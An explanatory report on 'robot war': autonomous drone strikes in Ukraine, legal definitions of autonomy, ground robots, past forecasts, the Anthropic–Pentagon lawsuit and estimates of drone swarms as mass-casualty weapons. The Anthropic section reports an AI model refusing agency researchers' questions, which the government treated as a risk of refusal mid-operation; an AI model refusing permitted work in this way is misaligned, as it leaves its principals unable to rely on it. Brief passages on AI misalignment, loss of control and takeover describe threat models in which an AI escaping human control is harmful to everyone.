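# Robot war and long-run catastrophe from autonomous machines

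## What do people mean by a robot war?

"Robot war" is a loose name for armed conflict in which machines do much of the fighting. People apply it to wars between states, which already send drones against each other, and also to an imagined war between machines and the human race. A drone pilot and a researcher who studies human extinction can therefore both speak of killer robots and misunderstand each other. The term has four meanings, which differ in who would decide to kill.

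### Four things that share the name

The most familiar meaning is people fighting with remotely operated robots, which a person steers and fires from a distance, even if the machine does some things by itself in between. If this counts as robot war, it has been going on for years. Most of the drones over Ukraine are of this kind, as are Ukraine's ground robots. A drone pilot watches video from the drone's camera, sent by radio or through a fibre-optic cable trailing behind the aircraft, picks out a target such as a truck or a soldier, and flies the drone into it. The pilot decides to kill, under orders from other people. Drones of all kinds account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from September 2026.

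People can also fight with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. The best-documented example comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, with no radio link to steer them. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage concluded that the software on one drone picked its exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three people nearby: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men (Hindustan Times, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three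 in Ukraine*).

So people decided to attack a petrol station, software selected which object there to hit, and nobody decided to kill Bubynets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports more broadly that experts believe these are the first deaths of any kind that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower claim is safer. In an older claim from the Ukrainian side, drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that ten drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Kyiv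 has not confirmed this.

A robot war can also mean a war between AI systems and humanity. This has never happened, but it is the premise of James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence network called Skynet decides, without orders from any general or president, to start a nuclear war and then sends machines to hunt down the survivors.

The last meaning is takeover with little or no fighting. An AI takeover means AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity, by force or otherwise, and some researchers argue that it would need no robots. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve, obey and protect people stop them from doing anything that might cause an injury. The robots give medical treatment to anyone who is unhappy about this until the unhappiness goes away. They win without an army or a battle, and not by killing, so the question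 of who decides to kill does not apply. A takeover could also happen if firms and governments handed over one function after another to AI systems until they could no longer take those functions back.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments and lawyers define military robots by function, whether or not they look like the metal soldier the word "robot" suggests. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) includes this wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition and adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

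Diplomats have slowly arrived at much the same definition. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a meeting transcript from the United Nations (2026), but the group settled much less about what states may do with such weapons. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reported from the treaty's review conference that November that governments had given the experts two more years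 and left open whether any rules would be binding.

A weapon can pass the functional test without using artificial intelligence. A naval mine passes on a broad reading of the test. The radar-guided guns that have defended warships since the 1970s also pass, firing at incoming missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. A large armed drone does not pass if a pilot controls it from a console.

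Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selecting a target is a chain of tasks, many of which people finish before launch. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. People decide beforehand that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of radar signals, and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then searches for radar emissions, compares them with the library, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. Sari calls the step left to the machine individuation, which is establishing that a particular emitter is the thing to hit.

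That step matters legally because the law of war requires an attacker to verify the specific object of an attack. Sari points out that a person can know mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The ICRC holds that people must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari replies that there is no specific target to judge at that point. If he is right, a person can be responsible for an autonomous attack but cannot have checked its specific target, so part of the judgement is left to the machine, whatever the rules call it.

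His account also resolves an apparent disagreement over Zaporizhzhia. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that machines were making decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track certain objects. Kushnikov was describing the work people did before launch, while Minaiev was describing what the machine still had to do afterwards.

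### One drone strike, described three ways

Soldiers and lawyers often describe the human role in an attack in terms of a loop. A person *in the loop* approves each attack, a person *on the loop* supervises and can stop it, and a person *out of the loop* does neither. The same small drone, with the same camera and cheap computer, can attack a petrol station in any of these three ways.

With a pilot in the loop, the drone sends back video, and the pilot finds a target, such as propane tanks, and marks it. Software may then keep the drone on the target the pilot chose for the last few seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both armies in Ukraine use it routinely.

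With an operator on the loop, the software finds the tanks and begins the attack while the operator watches, ready to call it off. The Pentagon counts this as autonomous because the weapon would go ahead if the operator did nothing. The operator can stop the attack only with a working link and enough time to react. Where both sides jam radio as heavily as they do along the Ukrainian front, the link can fail in mid-flight and leave the weapon unsupervised.

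Investigators in Zaporizhzhia found drones that operated with humans out of the loop. The drones had cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator, so nobody could have called them back. People had been involved a good deal before launch, but not after it.

All three strikes would look alike from the ground. Investigators could tell what had happened in July only because the drones carried an unencrypted commercial Nvidia minicomputer, from which they read the terrain images and the list of things the software had learned to attack. Counts of autonomous attacks based on video or press reports are therefore partly guesswork, and loose vocabulary makes them less reliable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes how routinely people confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

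The definition is harder to apply to software that proposes targets long before anyone launches a weapon. +972 Magazine and the Guardian have reported that Israeli systems called Lavender and The Gospel generate and rank targets for people to approve. The Israeli military rejects that account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Under Sari's definition, such software is decision support, because a human still makes the choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for a wider definition, under which the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. This view has some merit, since a person who approves a machine's suggestion in seconds may not add much judgement. But the narrower definition keeps attention on which attacks a person really chose, which is difficult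 to say under the wider one.

### The vocabulary of the larger dangers

None of the weapons above could turn on humanity. A drone that recognises propane tanks has no use for power over people and no way to get it. Arguments about AI fighting or displacing people concern far more general systems and have their own vocabulary.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy. Forecasters define it in different ways, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend. It differs from a malfunction, such as a Harpy diving on the wrong radar, because a misaligned system might competently do something that nobody wanted. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting in ways that people can no longer reliably predict, constrain or override.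 It can be partial or temporary, and takeover is its extreme form.

A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, although studies set the threshold in different places. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. The ending of Williamson's story, if it lasted, would be an existential disaster even though almost no one dies in it.

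### Where the picture of an uprising comes from

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the word "robot". Samuel Butler explored it in an 1863 article and again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters ban machinery as a precaution. Alan Turing cited the novel in 1951 when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The idea of a robot war came from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which took the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, the artificial workers revolt and kill most of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of how to make more of themselves.

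Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) moved the revolt onto a battlefield. One side in a war between the Soviet Union and the West builds small killing machines, which automatic underground factories produce and redesign without supervision. The new designs look like people, such as a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, so that soldiers will let them into the bunkers. By the end, the machines kill people on both sides and have begun to make weapons to use against one another. The best-known image of the same fear is the metal skeleton under human skin in *The Terminator*.

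Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, forecast a robot uprising in his 1997 book *March of the Machines*. He argued that economic incentives would drive automation, that arms races would make military robots increasingly autonomous, and that machines which altered themselves towards a "will to survive" would be the hardest to switch off. The argument does not require machines to hate people, and parts of it have aged well, but the timetable has not. The book's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years. John Durant, reviewing it in the *New Statesman*, objected that Warwick treated computers as if they had human motives, as when he suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win. Two Russian physiologists, Medvedev and Aldasheva, made the more practical objection that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled.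 This works only if the other machines remain under human control, which Warwick's forecast calls into question.

By 2012 the idea of a robot war was so well established that it dominated press coverage of a broader research programme. That November the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, to work on biotechnology, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. The BBC's headline was about the risk of a robot uprising wiping out the human race, and other outlets invoked the Terminator.

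Fiction adds three things that most risk researchers do not assume: malice, human-shaped soldiers, and a long, fairly even fight. Stephen Hawking thought the real risk was competence in pursuit of the wrong goals, and compared it to a person who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme but has nothing against ants. The drone that killed Bubynets looked like a model aeroplane, and if a capable system did set out to kill everyone, a disease would probably be more efficient than an army of androids. Some scholars expect that a real takeover attempt would succeed or fail quickly. A quick outcome makes a poor plot, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the pull towards scenarios with better plots "good story bias". Price has nonetheless defended science fiction as a way of seeing how wide the range of futures is. Dick's story supports him, since its machines begin as ordinary weapons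 in an ordinary war, and their makers have stopped watching the factory.

"In a few years, we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie," Minaiev said of the drones over his city. The wreckage he had seen supports the fear of a danger that is near and easy to picture. The dangers that could kill millions of people or end human control over the future are larger but much less certain, and they have left no wreckage.

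## How far are wars already fought by autonomous machines?

Robots do much of the dangerous work on the Ukrainian front, but people still steer most of them. News coverage often describes the growing number of robots in a way that suggests more machines are choosing whom to kill. Ukraine's ground robots completed four times as many missions in October 2026 as in January, but they still needed soldiers to drive them remotely. Aerial drones are more autonomous, mostly in the last seconds of flight.

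### What the ground robots do

Most of the ground robots look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks, as Noone writes in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (2026). They carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring the wounded back. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 of these missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026) on the news site Censor.NET. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the ministry counted a record 31,398 in October. The widely quoted total of 112,000 covers January to the first week of September.

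President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in April that there had been more than 22,000 missions in three months. This fits the ministry's monthly figures, which add up to about 24,500 for January to March, but both numbers come from the Ukrainian government, so their agreement is weak evidence. Units log their own missions in a military database called Delta. Each successful mission earns points the unit can spend on equipment, according to the Kyiv Independent, so soldiers have a reason to record every trip. The upward trend is probably still real, because the ministry has signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026 and individual brigades describe the same growth.

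Russia uses ground robots too, and Ukraine's counts of those it has hit show how unreliable wartime totals can be. One Ukrainian tally puts the number hit in 2026 alone at more than 4,000. The General Staff's tally, which starts in 2022, stood at only 3,213 on 23 November, as Vivdych notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The count for one year cannot exceed the total for all five, so either the two offices are counting different things or one of them is wrong.

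Very few of the missions involve shooting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. She attributes the demand for robots to how supplies reach the front. Trucks stop well to the rear, where soldiers move the load to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and carry it the last stretch on their backs, under Russian drone surveillance all the way. Robots take over that last stretch. Losing a robot costs money, but soldiers doing the same job could be killed or wounded, and fetching the casualties may require another trip. In one rescue of a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, the Russians destroyed six robots before the seventh brought him out. Bidochko concludes that the robots mostly take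 over labour and add little killing power.

### Fighting without infantry

The small minority of robots that are armed gets most of the attention. Late in 2025, officers of Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that a single robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands ground robots in the corps, said that nothing else was at the position. The story rests on these officers' word. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that the robot was remotely controlled, so a soldier was aiming the gun. It also needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so a crew had to service it about twenty times.

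Zinkevych also says that in the summer of 2025 his unit became the first in history to storm a position and take prisoners using only ground robots and drones. Two Russians surrendered to machines whose pilot was miles away. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko write in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report, that the claim to be first is hard to corroborate. Zelensky announced on 14 April 2026 that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only ground and aerial drones, and The National (2026) treated this as the debut of robots in human warfare. Zelensky may have been describing the capture from the previous summer. Noone reports that in a later action near Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, operators killed five Russian infiltrators using three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns. None of these accounts describes a robot choosing its own targets.

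In the largest reported robot assault, at the end of October 2026, at least 28 Ukrainian ground robots crossed no man's land in daylight, with no soldiers reported alongside them. Eighteen carried a pair of single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were rolling bombs. Russian forces seem to have spotted them from far away and destroyed them, mainly with piloted explosive drones. This account comes from the Russian side. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the footage to a pro-Russian blogger and reports no confirmation by the Ukrainian command, as of 6 November, of either the number or the result. Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, nonetheless calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, but notes that the Russian video does not show whether any robot got close enough to fire.

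Axe expects the next 28 to have a better chance, because the machines are cheap and Ukraine makes them in large numbers. His best evidence is an operation called Vivaldi, in which the same army corps says it retook 277 square kilometres. Robots cleared mines, fired grenade launchers at Russian trenches and then blew themselves up inside them. Heavy drones carried other armed robots over the front and set them down behind Russian positions. Defence24 also reports that the corps used electronic warfare to keep Russian drones away during the advance. The robots worked as part of an attack that people had prepared in several ways, but they were slow targets when sent across open ground by day.

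### What the software does in flight

When a typical small drone with AI guidance attacks, a person makes the most important choices and software handles supporting tasks.

People first decide where the drone will go and what it may attack. If satellite navigation is jammed on the way, software can work out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July carried such images. Near the target, a recognition program compares the camera's picture with examples it was trained on, such as trucks or armoured vehicles. According to the military analyst Oleksii Hetman in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the computer finds an object that resembles these examples and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to fly towards it, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

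Last-mile autonomy guides a drone over the last few hundred metres to its target, where it is flying low and close to enemy jammers. The pilot normally marks the target at the start of this stretch. In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry required drones to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. According to the Hindustan Times, which describes the tests, the ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Such strikes could still be a small share of the total.

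The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module for this last stretch, starting at $150, and says that it raises hit rates two to five times. This is the seller's own estimate, but even a doubling would quickly recover the module's price. Ukrainian intelligence says that it has found small Nvidia computers in several Russian weapons, including the V2U drone and a cruise missile. These computers could run recognition software, but they can also handle navigation, so their presence does not show that a weapon picked its own target.

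Ground robots lag behind drones because they have to find their way around craters, mud and wire that drones can fly over. Noone reports that even the latest machine vision has difficulty with the churned-up ground between the lines. Humanoid robots, the popular image of a robot soldier, are further off still. Ukraine's army considers them heavy, expensive and likely to fall over.

### Who decides to fire?

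Soldiers who run these machines tend to insist that they make the decision. "The final decision must always be made by a human," Zinkevych told Kottasová and colleagues, and he asked how anyone could be sure that a machine would tell friend from foe. The Defence Ministry also says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. These statements fit the drones on which a pilot marks the target and what is known of the ground robots.

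They fit other cases less well. One expert in UNN's report thinks it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons and expects operators to remain for years. He says an operator might guide the drone to the target area, and if contact is then lost, the drone searches for the target and identifies it alone. Such a weapon is autonomous by the functional definition, so the expert differs only in how he uses the word. When an officer says that a human decides, this may mean that somebody approved the strike on a particular truck, or only that somebody sent the drone to a road where there would be trucks.

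Ukraine's Hornet drones hunt lorries up to 100 kilometres behind the front. The National reports that they can act autonomously and destroyed more than 125 lorries in May 2026. It is not known how many of those lorries a person chose as targets. One of UNN's experts says that practically every video Ukrainian units publish of long-range strikes on Russian supplies shows AI being used to select and recognise targets. If attacks in which no person chooses the target have become routine anywhere, it is probably on these supply roads, where the radio link is weakest and most vehicles are military.

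There is still little evidence that a machine has killed people after choosing its own target. The unconfirmed Ukrainian case from 2024 was a single trial near Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the quadcopters had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The Zaporizhzhia attack is far better documented, but the software there was aiming at an object, and people died because the drone failed to fly around a building beside the petrol station, according to The Insider. A remotely piloted drone can also crash into a building, although its pilot might see the building in time to avoid it.

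### Jamming, missing soldiers and the limits of robots

Engineers can get around the heavy jamming by using fibre-optic cable, by having nearby drones relay each other's signals, or by building drones that don't need a link to an operator. A drone without a link has no connection to jam, and it sends out no signal that could reveal where its operator is. The military case for autonomy in Ukraine rests largely on these two advantages. It holds even if the software judges targets less well than a pilot, because the commander is comparing it with a pilot whose screen has gone blank.

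Ground robots are under less of this pressure for the moment because many use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which is harder to jam than ordinary radio. SpaceX cut off the Russian army's unauthorised terminals in February 2026. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that Russia is working with China on ways to block the service. He expects that Ukraine is working hard on autonomous ground robots and will probably succeed at scale.

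Ukraine's shortage of soldiers also pushes it toward fighting with machines. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone 2026) describes front-line units at 50% to 60% of full strength, and some sectors where at most a dozen fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts estimate that the army is short 300,000 people overall. Ukraine's goal for 2026 was to replace about a third of its infantry with drones and robots.

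Remote control helps with only part of that shortage. Ukrainian captain Oleksandr Yabchanka pointed out that every ground robot needs a crew. "So far, we haven’t reduced personnel, we’ve reduced risk," he said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (2025). For an army to need far fewer soldiers, one person would have to direct many machines, and the machines would have to do more of the work themselves. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

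Richer armies are moving in that direction with more expensive machines. The US Air Force ordered two uncrewed jets, which it calls semi-autonomous, into production in June 2026 and wants more than 150 by the end of the decade. In October an F-22 pilot in flight gave one of them general instructions, and its software worked out how to follow them. In January Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones under a single soldier. The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another instead of being steered one by one, and the software in this one was supposed to let them replan their routes when jammed. Nobody has independently verified the demonstration. Neither country has shown these systems in a war against an enemy who jams and shoots back.

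Analysts doubt that any of this lets robots hold territory by themselves. A machine gun on tracks can stop soldiers crossing a field, as the 45-day story suggests. Kirichenko gives the example of small groups of soldiers who slip between positions and hide in a town. The machine gun is much less useful against them, because somebody has to search the buildings and stay in them. Tollast compares ground robots without infantry to tanks without infantry. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, formerly Ukraine's commander-in-chief, accepts that robots already allow some soldiers to leave the front but thinks the technology is not good enough to replace people at scale. These judgements are about today's remotely controlled machines. They would be weaker if robots could climb stairs, and they offer little reassurance about machines that only have to destroy, not hold ground.

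### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some predictions of robot armies are now old enough to check. In the defence authorization act for the 2001 fiscal year, the US Congress set the goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed both targets. By 2015 American soldiers had used thousands of small robots to find and dispose of bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Army had no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service.

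The act asked only for remotely controlled machines, so the difficulty of teaching a computer to choose targets did not cause the failure. Driving a fighting vehicle from a distance was itself difficult, and an army with plenty of soldiers had little need to try. Congress was right that armies would turn to remotely controlled ground vehicles, but eleven years after the deadline even Ukraine, which had thousands of them and a desperate need, was using nearly all of them for transport rather than combat. This is also a reason for some caution about Kyiv's goal of replacing a third of its infantry.

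AI and robotics researchers made a more modest prediction in *Autonomous Weapons*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in July 2015. They wrote that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible in practice "within years, not decades". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria, and they excluded drones whose pilots make the targeting decisions. If the story from Bakhmut is true, similar quadcopters killed two soldiers nine years later. The Zaporizhzhia attack came after eleven years, which is about the longest gap that still fits "years, not decades". A prediction of feasibility is also easy to get right, and the radar-hunting Harpy had already passed a functional test of autonomy by 2015, though against a much simpler kind of target.

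The signatories were right about price as well. They predicted that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials and would become cheap, and the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones sells from $249. But they also expected these weapons to become the Kalashnikovs of the future, which has not happened so far. Remotely piloted drones, which the letter had excluded, did become cheap and common enough to deserve the comparison. Their human pilots, wearing video headsets, were easy to train and guided them very well until jamming became severe.

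The first widely reported case of an autonomous weapon in combat comes from Libya and is still disputed. In a report to the Security Council in March 2021, a UN panel of experts described how forces allied to the Tripoli government had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, among the weapons, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel gave no evidence that the drone had flown in autonomous mode in any particular attack, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, but many newspapers took the report to mean that a robot had hunted down and killed a person for the first time. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

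The panel was right that a weapon of this kind had reached an ordinary war. But a weapon's data sheet is poor evidence of how soldiers used it, and nobody published data from a computer recovered from the wreckage in Libya, which could have settled the question. Any treaty that came out of the Geneva talks would face the same difficulty in establishing how a weapon was used.

There are too few past forecasts to support a general rule, but so far the researchers who said that a technology could soon be built have been more accurate than the legislators who said how much of it an army would have.

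### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over whether AI is good enough to choose targets led to a lawsuit. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplies its model Claude to the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

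Its chief executive set out the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that today's frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general models, "are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He added that such weapons would need oversight and safeguards that do not yet exist, and that the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

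Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of war, replied on social media that Amodei was a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. Insults aside, Michael's side has a serious argument about authority. Elected governments are accountable for the use of force, and a supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part in that decision without being accountable for it. Amodei concedes part of this in his statement, agreeing that the department makes military decisions and may choose another contractor. The department went further in March and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed it to bar the company's products from military contracts.

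In court, the department raised its own concern about reliability, that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and people would die. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

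Amodei worried that a model would attack when it should not, while the department worried that a model would not act when ordered to. Both worries are reasonable, but they conflict. Training a model to refuse some instructions may prevent an unlawful strike, but it also makes the model harder for a commander to depend on. Pilots can refuse orders too, but armies have had a long time to work out what should happen when they do.

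In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a different law that does not require the supplier to have intended harm. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. The Washington judges could decide whether the department's fear was reasonable without finding out how well Claude would choose targets, so Amodei's claim about accuracy remains untested in public.

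The answer would matter less to Ukraine than the size of the dispute suggests. Amodei said that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning, simulation and cyber operations, and that the contracts had never included fully autonomous weapons. The software used over Zaporizhzhia was a narrow program running on a cheap computer, and its makers did not need an AI company's permission to use it.

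## Could people use robot forces to kill millions or seize power?

A robot that does exactly what its owner orders can help cause a catastrophe if the owner wants to kill a great many people or rule them by force. Until now, doing either has required the help of many people. More than half a million people died in about a hundred days during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The political scientist Scott Straus has estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the killing, most of them using machetes, clubs or small arms. The organisers had to persuade, pay or frighten enough soldiers, militiamen and neighbours to take part.

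With machines that need no operator, a few people might be able to carry out a massacre that once required the participation of a large part of a country's population, or overthrow a government that human soldiers would have refused to attack.

### The case that small armed drones are weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since the mid-2010s that the main danger of autonomous weapons is how many of them one person could use at once. Russell (2016) writes in *Robots in war* that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, with practically a whole state supporting those soldiers. Just a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. He calls a weapon scalable if its owner can do more harm simply by having more of it, which is true of nuclear bombs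 but not of rifles.

Russell (2022) worries much less about autonomous tanks or submarines than about small machines built to kill people. He describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill one person at close range and that factories might eventually produce very cheaply. He thinks a weapon that lets someone kill a million people by typing a command is self-evidently a weapon of mass destruction. When he presented the idea to diplomats in Geneva in 2017, with a short film called *Slaughterbots*, the Russian ambassador replied angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

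*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a forum post written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on these weapons, estimates that killing 100,000 people with drones could cost $40 million. The calculation starts with a guess that each drone could cost $100. It then assumes that half of them succeed and doubles the cost to allow for delivery, which gives $400 per death. For comparison, the post cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead would kill about 200,000 people in San Francisco. Such a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after a country has spent billions developing one.

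Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone swarms, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, partly because their owners can make them large enough to exceed any casualty threshold, and partly because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A machine would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, and a wounded soldier from one who is still fighting, even when the view is poor or the enemy is disguised. Kallenborn suspects that this requires near-human intelligence.

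Russell fears almost the opposite. A properly programmed swarm, he writes, could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group. That swarm would need to be good at telling people apart, at least by appearance. But a mass killer could also use a swarm that is bad at it. Poor recognition does little to deter a government that wants to terrorise civilians, though it makes a swarm useless to an army that wants to spare them.

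Kallenborn's evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge is weaker. He notes that the chipmaker Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and says the larger fleet could certainly cause mass casualties if each drone had a bomb. But Intel's drones were performing light shows, so they followed planned routes through empty sky and did not have to find people.

### What Ukraine's drones suggest about the numbers

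The war in Ukraine offers a way to check these estimates, because the Ukrainian government publishes figures for the drones it makes and the people they hit, though it has an interest in both numbers being large. A person steers nearly all of these drones, so the figures show what cheap flying explosives can do, but we can learn little from them about the autonomy that worries Russell.

President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A deputy defence minister gave a lower figure, describing a plan for 7 million in 2026, up from 800,000 made in 2023 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone in 2026 (UA.News, 2026,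 *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*). A pilot flies this type by camera.

According to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026), the Defence Ministry counted about 2 million verified drone strikes from the start of January to 17 November 2026. That is more than 6,000 a day. The ministry says the strikes killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers. At the rate Zelensky gave, Ukrainian factories made about 8.8 million drones over the same period, or roughly 27 for every soldier killed or seriously wounded. The forum post assumed two drones for every death.

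The difference in cost is larger still. An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security, so 27 of them cost around $10,000. That leaves out the reconnaissance drones and expensive long-range drones that Ukraine also needs. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, puts the 2025 budget for Ukrainian-made drones at about $18.5 billion, not counting $5 billion added later. In the same year, drones killed or critically wounded nearly 240,000 Russian soldiers, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*. That works out to about $77,000 per soldier. If the front line is a fair guide, the post's $400 is therefore too low by a factor of roughly 25 to 200.

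The Ukrainian rate may not apply to attacks on civilians. It understates what the same number of drones could do to unprotected people, because Russian soldiers shelter in dugouts, move in very small groups and jam the drones' radio links, while people in an ordinary city do none of this. Many Ukrainian drones were also never meant to hit a person. Some carry only cameras, and others hunt vehicles or enemy drones. On the other hand, human pilots are good at spotting a man under a tree. Nobody has shown in public that cheap software can match them, and the drone that picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia missed it.

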